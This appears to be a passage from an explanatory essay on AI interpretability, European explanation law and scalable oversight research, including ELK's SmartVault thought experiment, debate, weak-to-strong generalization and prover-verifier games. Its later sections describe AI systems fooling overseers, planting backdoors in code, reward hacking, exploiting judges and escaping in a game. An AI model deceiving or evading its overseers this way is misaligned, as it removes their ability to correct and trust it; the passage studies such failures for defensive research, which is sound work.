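In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones from the start. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it misrepresents one decision in ten, and the user can't tell which ones.

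Rudin denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its makers keep the method secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a learning program to find a short list of rules that did about as well on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

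- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences;
- the person has more than three earlier offences.

A judge can see what these rules leave out, and a defendant can point out that the court has miscounted his offences. With a secret formula that uses many more facts, a typing error may go unnoticed. Readable rules can still be unfair. Arrest records partly reflect where the police choose to look, and some people will object to using age or sex at all. But people can argue about this because they know what the rules are.

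London and Rudin mostly have different data in mind. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables with a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. An image has millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that explain each answer by showing similar parts of known examples, and these do nearly as well as ordinary networks on some tasks. But nobody has an interpretable model that tells a man's retina from a woman's as well as Google's network did. It therefore makes sense to try an interpretable model first, and to accept an opaque one only where it is clearly more accurate and people have tested it under the conditions where they will use it.

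*Critical Engagement* (2025) gives another reason to prefer transparency. Doctors who can see how a model reached its recommendation can decide whether to change their own judgement, and may become better doctors. The bone-age department's experience supports this, since a single fact about the wrist bones might have let its doctors learn from the tool or reject it with good reason. The lung radiologists are a partial counterexample, because they engaged critically with a tool whose reasoning they couldn't see.

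### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows opaque models in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and medicine, but it sets duties for the companies that make them and for deployers, the organisations that use them.

Article 13 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

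Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. A program inside a medical device normally falls under a different annex, so a patient usually can't use Article 86 to ask why a tool marked her X-ray.

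These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of them. Its preamble gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cobalt lists medical devices among these products.

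The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which includes Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Act's general start date hasn't changed for provisions without a date of their own. But the right may have little effect before December 2027, because makers don't yet have to give deployers the information needed for a good explanation.

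### "Meaningful information"

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a similar right. Someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a judgment of 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the credit firm had reached its assessment. The court held that the firm had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula or a description of every computing step would not. If the firm claimed the information was a trade secret, it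 had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh her rights against the firm's.

Suppose a lender's formula gives one point for each 100 euros of monthly income and three for each year at the same address. The lender requires 60 points, and an applicant has 55. The lender could tell her that 500 euros more a month, or two more years at her address, would have been enough. She could then check whether the lender had her income right, and she would know what to change.

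A lender can also produce this kind of answer for an opaque network by changing one input at a time and running the network again. The answer accurately describes how the network responds to that change. But a network may treat income differently depending on dozens of other facts, so the lender can choose which of many changes to report and leave out a more revealing one. The court also asked for the principles that the firm applied, and it isn't obvious that anyone could state them for a network with no short description. The judgment leaves open what should happen if nobody can.

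The GDPR and Article 86 are about the reasons for a particular decision, while Article 14 is mainly about a system's limits, and a person can know either without the other. A hospital can find out that its tool misses more nodules on scans from an older machine without learning why the tool circled a particular spot, and a loan applicant can learn exactly why a lender turned her down without learning how often the lender's model is wrong.

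Knowing a system's limits is usually more useful to an overseer, because she then knows when to be suspicious. Testing can establish many of these limits, but people test only the conditions they think of, and they can easily overlook some, such as the race of the patients whose X-rays a network reads. If Pomerleau had known that his driving network was following the grass, he could have predicted that it would fail at a bridge. Knowing a system's reasons is therefore more useful when conditions are likely to change.

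### Duties that people may be unable to meet

Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that nearly all depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

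His survey included the draft of the AI Act, and his evidence bears on most of the requirements in Article 14. The article requires overseers to be aware that they may rely on a system too much, but studies have found that training and explicit warnings don't eliminate this tendency. Overseers must also interpret output correctly, yet police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. They must be able to override the system, but people often override good advice and accept bad advice. American judges have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and in some places they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same score.

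Green thinks the task itself is the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He also thinks the rules requiring this oversight do harm, because they make a poor system look safe and shift the blame to the person with the least power over it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial match, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

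The evidence against casual oversight is strong. The AI Omnibus also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, from ensuring that staff have enough of it to taking measures that support it, although the Act still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems. But the evidence doesn't rule out that people can oversee algorithms under some conditions. The lung radiologists regularly rejected some of their tool's marks for reasons they could give. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who caught many of an algorithm's errors. People using equally accurate AI did well with the birds and badly with the hotel reviews. Success seems to depend on whether the overseer has the skill, the time and some evidence apart from the machine's answer.

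Most of the experiments also measure average accuracy, but overseers have other purposes too. Suppose a benefits office processes 10,000 claims, and its staff wrongly overrule the algorithm in 50 of them but stop it from cutting off 20 families because of a corrupted file. The staff have lowered accuracy overall, but the office might gladly accept that trade-off. Real staff might not notice the corrupted file, though, because people are poor at watching for rare events.

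European law has also moved against the empty forms of oversight that Green criticises. He pointed out that an agency could escape a ban on purely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a person's signature on the final decision no longer guarantees an exemption.

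Article 14 can be read in a similar way. It requires the maker to design a system that people can oversee effectively. Regulators who take "effectively" seriously could require a trial in which typical users, with their usual workload, try to catch typical errors. The breast radiologists' tool might have failed such a trial, and the lung tool might have passed. Requiring trials would bring the Act close to Green's proposal, under which an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval before using an algorithm. The technical standards could require such trials or only a warning in the manual.

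Such a trial is possible only when someone can find out which of the machine's answers were wrong. A hospital can wait for biopsy results, and a lender can see who repays. When overseers couldn't do a system's work themselves and no later outcome will show whether it was right, they may not even be able to measure how badly they are overseeing it.

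## Can people supervise a system that knows more than they do?

Researchers working on scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable systems, even when no later outcome will show whether the judgment was correct. The field's best-known example is a thought experiment about a burglary.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

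The owner can't follow most of these plans, and some could produce a good video without protecting the diamond. Suppose a plan lets a thief take the diamond and hang a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, so its internal numbers must contain information about the tampering, which ARC calls latent knowledge.

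The obvious remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply the right answers for simple plans and hope that the reporter is also right about complicated ones. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which turns the predictor's information into an answer, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

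| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a crooked picture | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a perfect picture | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters do equally well in training because they differ only in the last case, which people can't label. If people mislabel some of the data, the human simulator does better because it makes the same mistakes.

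Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so their feedback can depend only on what they can observe. A system that gives whatever answer they would approve therefore gets the best possible score under any conditions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

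The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal numbers as well as its answers.

### If the predictor has no word for "diamond"

Translation is easy if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, because the reporter can search those points for the diamond. It gets harder the more the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither more nor less detailed than ours and have no short explanation.

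Such a mismatch also makes training more likely to favor the human simulator. A direct translator has to connect human concepts to the ones the predictor uses, which may take a long calculation. A human simulator needs only the video and a model of how people think, and neither gets more complicated as the predictor does.

ARC tests proposals by having one researcher suggest a training method and another look for a conceivable case where it fails. A single such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method.

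One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. She exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training should reject it. But training could still produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100. It would answer every training question correctly but miss an attack based on physics nobody knows.

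*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains a model to take on an honest persona, using comments written by another model that is told whether each response came from biased or unbiased instructions. A reviewer who saw only the response wouldn't have this information, so imitating such a reviewer isn't enough to reproduce the comments. The training data still covers only biases that somebody thought to plant.

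Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach people enough to label the difficult cases. This could fail if training a network is a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. Predicting how a protein folds, for example, might take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, but they might not recognise familiar objects in it, such as a diamond.

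ARC also considered penalising features that a human simulator is likely to have. One penalty applies to reporters that depend on the predictor's final output, the video, since a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. In this case, a reporter can determine that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it can determine whether the diamond is safe, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

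In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas, and according to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster in each of a series of videos. At some speed the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "no" to "yes" although the thief has done almost the same thing. But the predictor might store facts as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would change its numbers only slightly but change the meaning a lot. A direct translator's answers would then jump too.

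ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that these failures may or may not occur in practice. The counterexamples show that none of the methods is safe in every conceivable case, which matters if one failure could be a disaster. They aren't evidence that ordinary training usually produces human simulators, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### A strong pupil with a weak teacher

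Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. This let them compare the results with the right answers, which they knew:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
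3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the highest accuracy it could be expected to reach. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model gets 60% right, the larger model gets 70% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80%, the share recovered is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or one half. The share would be zero if the larger model only copied the small model, and negative if it did worse than the small model. At 55%, for example, it would be minus one quarter.

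The larger models almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero for the weakest teachers and above 40% when teacher and pupil were close in size. Models recovered the least, usually about 10%, when predicting which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer. This is the task closest to how companies train chatbots on human judgements.

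A pupil can outperform its teacher because the larger model has already learned a lot from its original training, so the labels only have to show which of its abilities to use. The teacher's mistakes may also be harder to learn than the task itself. Burns and colleagues found that larger pupils copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes. When the researchers also rewarded the pupil for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest pupil and smallest teacher.

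These results are encouraging for the vault problem, since the pupils didn't simply learn to simulate their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues point out two ways their test may be too easy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting people's judgements, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4's training did little to teach it how a small model errs. Their models had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas nobody has written down the knowledge that a superhuman model would need to report.

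Later theory supports the explanation based on the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes results in which the pupil outperforms its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's errors, and its improvement correlates with how much the two disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on how good the teacher is, and warns against training the pupil on the teacher's labels for too long.

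The method is also less reliable when conditions change. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the strong model often does worse than its weak teachers on data unlike what they had learned from. Their remedy, which uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each, beat other methods by more than 30% on the unfamiliar data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies misleading cues like the grass that Pomerleau's driving network followed, and also proposes a remedy.

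Other researchers try to use weak labels more selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses finding out whether the strong model already knows an answer, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more useful labels for training models to check biological reasoning. But developers can calculate the share recovered only by comparing results with correct answers. When nobody has those answers, developers have to assume that a method works as well as it did on tasks people could check.

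### Two debaters and a judge

Developers can try to strengthen the supervision instead of hoping that a model improves on weak supervision. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The researchers hoped that an equally capable opponent could expose a lie more easily than the liar could defend it.

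Suppose a system states the sum of a billion numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The system has to give the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the stated total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums must be wrong, and an opponent picks that half. The system then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge can catch the false total by looking up that number instead of adding up the whole list.

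Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how much debate could help a judge. A judge who reads one argument can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. With a debate, she can settle any question in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. It includes everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a claim that White can force a win in a board game covers every possible reply by Black, so it may have no short proof. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to see who wins.

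This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If the debater with the winning position makes a mistake, the judge learns something false.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explains that an AI system may reach its answer by a short calculation that would be impossibly long if written out in steps a person could judge. Debaters can therefore explore only one path through the long version, which works only if the honest debater can tell which path leads to the error.

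Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried debate with people in all the roles and found that it often failed. A dishonest debater could make an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and splits the claim into 1,000 parts, each denying that the number has a factor in a particular range. The opponent can tell that the number isn't prime, because quick tests show this without finding a factor. But neither debater knows which range contains the factor. If only one part is false and the opponent challenges a part at random, it has a 99.9% chance of challenging a true one and losing. (In this case it could show the judge the quick test. The real worry is a system that has learned to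 recognise a false claim but has no such test to show.)

The proposed solution makes the opponent's job easier. The opponent assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 parts, and the first debater has to find one where the probability is wrong. The opponent can safely assign 99.9% to every part, because the first debater doesn't know which part is false either. If the parts are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is then about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the claim.

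The mathematical guarantee holds only for stable arguments, where small errors in the probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. The argument about the prime isn't stable, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the total from 37% to 90%. Honest debaters also need a stable argument to win, and they may not be able to find one even when their claim is true.

### How judges have done

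Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, however, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when the debaters had no extra information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

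In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates that relied on the debaters' greater ability. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experiments had 507 human participants in total. For comparison, the study also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

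| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% accuracy isn't far above guessing. The judges also started below 50%, which left more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed. The evidence for this is very weak, because accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 58.4% and the change was not significant.

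Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Before the debate, both were already far more accurate than the people. Discussion among several similar AI judges didn't help. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, though this pattern reversed when the judges were more varied.

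*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to AI judges. On claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points to 70.1%. AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5%. The two studies suggest that an AI judge may be more accurate than a person while gaining less from the debate.

Developers would mostly use debate to produce training signals, so a judge has to stay accurate as the debaters learn from her decisions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use of debate, with a critic arguing about a proposed answer before a weaker model rates it. Carro and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2026. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In the other, it improved mathematical accuracy,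 but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Solutions written to be checked

A judge's job is also easier if a system's answers are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

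The researchers then trained two models together. A small model, the verifier, estimated whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

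The sneaky role prevents an easy form of cheating. If the prover only had to convince the verifier, it could learn a confident style that the verifier associates with correct answers. When the sneaky role produces wrong solutions in the same style, the verifier has to check for mistakes instead.

People weren't part of this training, but over the rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. Training this way also produces a model that is good at writing persuasive wrong answers.

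The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check, but it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the problem-solving model alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check and accuracy didn't fall, but the method still needs a proper test with people.

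A legible solution doesn't have to show how the model found the answer, just as the factors 83 and 97 don't show how someone factored 8,051. The method also requires problems with known answers and the right difference in size between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

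### When the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers have to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a fault the Houdini may have hidden. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company. In Debate, the Guard is the judge.

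Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H. The chance that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In Debate, models with higher general ratings were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdinis more than Guards, mainly because the deliberately faulty programs that stronger Houdinis wrote worked as intended more often.

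People might oversee a very capable system through a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The smaller gaps in capability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

A chain of oversight steps can help, but only in a game that already favours the overseer. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first Guard, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, or 6% together, which is worse than a single step. If Guards have a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together, but with three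 steps the total falls to 56%.

Using the ratings they had measured and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a 400-point gap:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's rate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows, and Debate's levels off at about 50%.

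These estimates are rough because the games are simple, the models were only role-playing deception as instructed, and Chatbot Arena partly measures whether people like an answer. Current models are also much stronger than the ones in the study. The more lasting design lesson is that a chain of overseers can't make up for a task on which extra ability helps the deceiver more than the Guard.

### Does an overseer need to understand?

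Some researchers want oversight to end in human understanding. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that whenever people rely on a system's answer, a person will have fully understood why it is correct. The judge in the billion-number example understands why the procedure exposes a false total, but she learns almost nothing about the list, so she falls short of that hope.

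Checking outcomes requires even less. Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, and a biopsy can show whether a network was right about a tumour. This works when the outcome is visible, arrives in time, and is outside the system's control. The vault's camera fails the last condition because a plan can change what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues think it would be dangerous to rely on adding more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

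Overseers can also examine a model's internal states without being able to name them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched language models for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as truth should. They didn't need to tell the model which statements were true. But directions that represent something other than truth can meet the same condition. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a text mentions a character's opinion, the method can find what the character believes instead of what is true, much as a system in the vault example could report what the human observer believes.

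Christiano suggested in 2022 that overseers could simply check whether a prediction has its usual cause. Suppose that, in thousands of ordinary cases, one pattern of internal activity produces the prediction that a camera will show a diamond. If a new plan leads to the same prediction through a different pattern, the overseer can reject the plan without knowing what the pattern represents. The overseer would also reject some harmless new plans, and would need a reliable way to tell an unusual cause from ordinary variation. The method is a promising use of representations that researchers can identify but not interpret, though nobody has shown that it works on a system with knowledge people lack.

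Using other AI systems as judges is the easiest method to apply on a large scale, and developers already do it. It is reasonable when people have tested the judge on similar cases. But judges trained on similar data can share mistakes, as image classifiers do with altered photographs, and a person who can't do the task can't easily notice them.

An overseer can learn a good deal about each check by staging tests with known answers. The vault's owner can stage every theft she can think of and see whether the outcome check, the internal alarm or the AI judge detects it. She needs to understand the check well enough to know what would defeat it, even if she never understands the plans.
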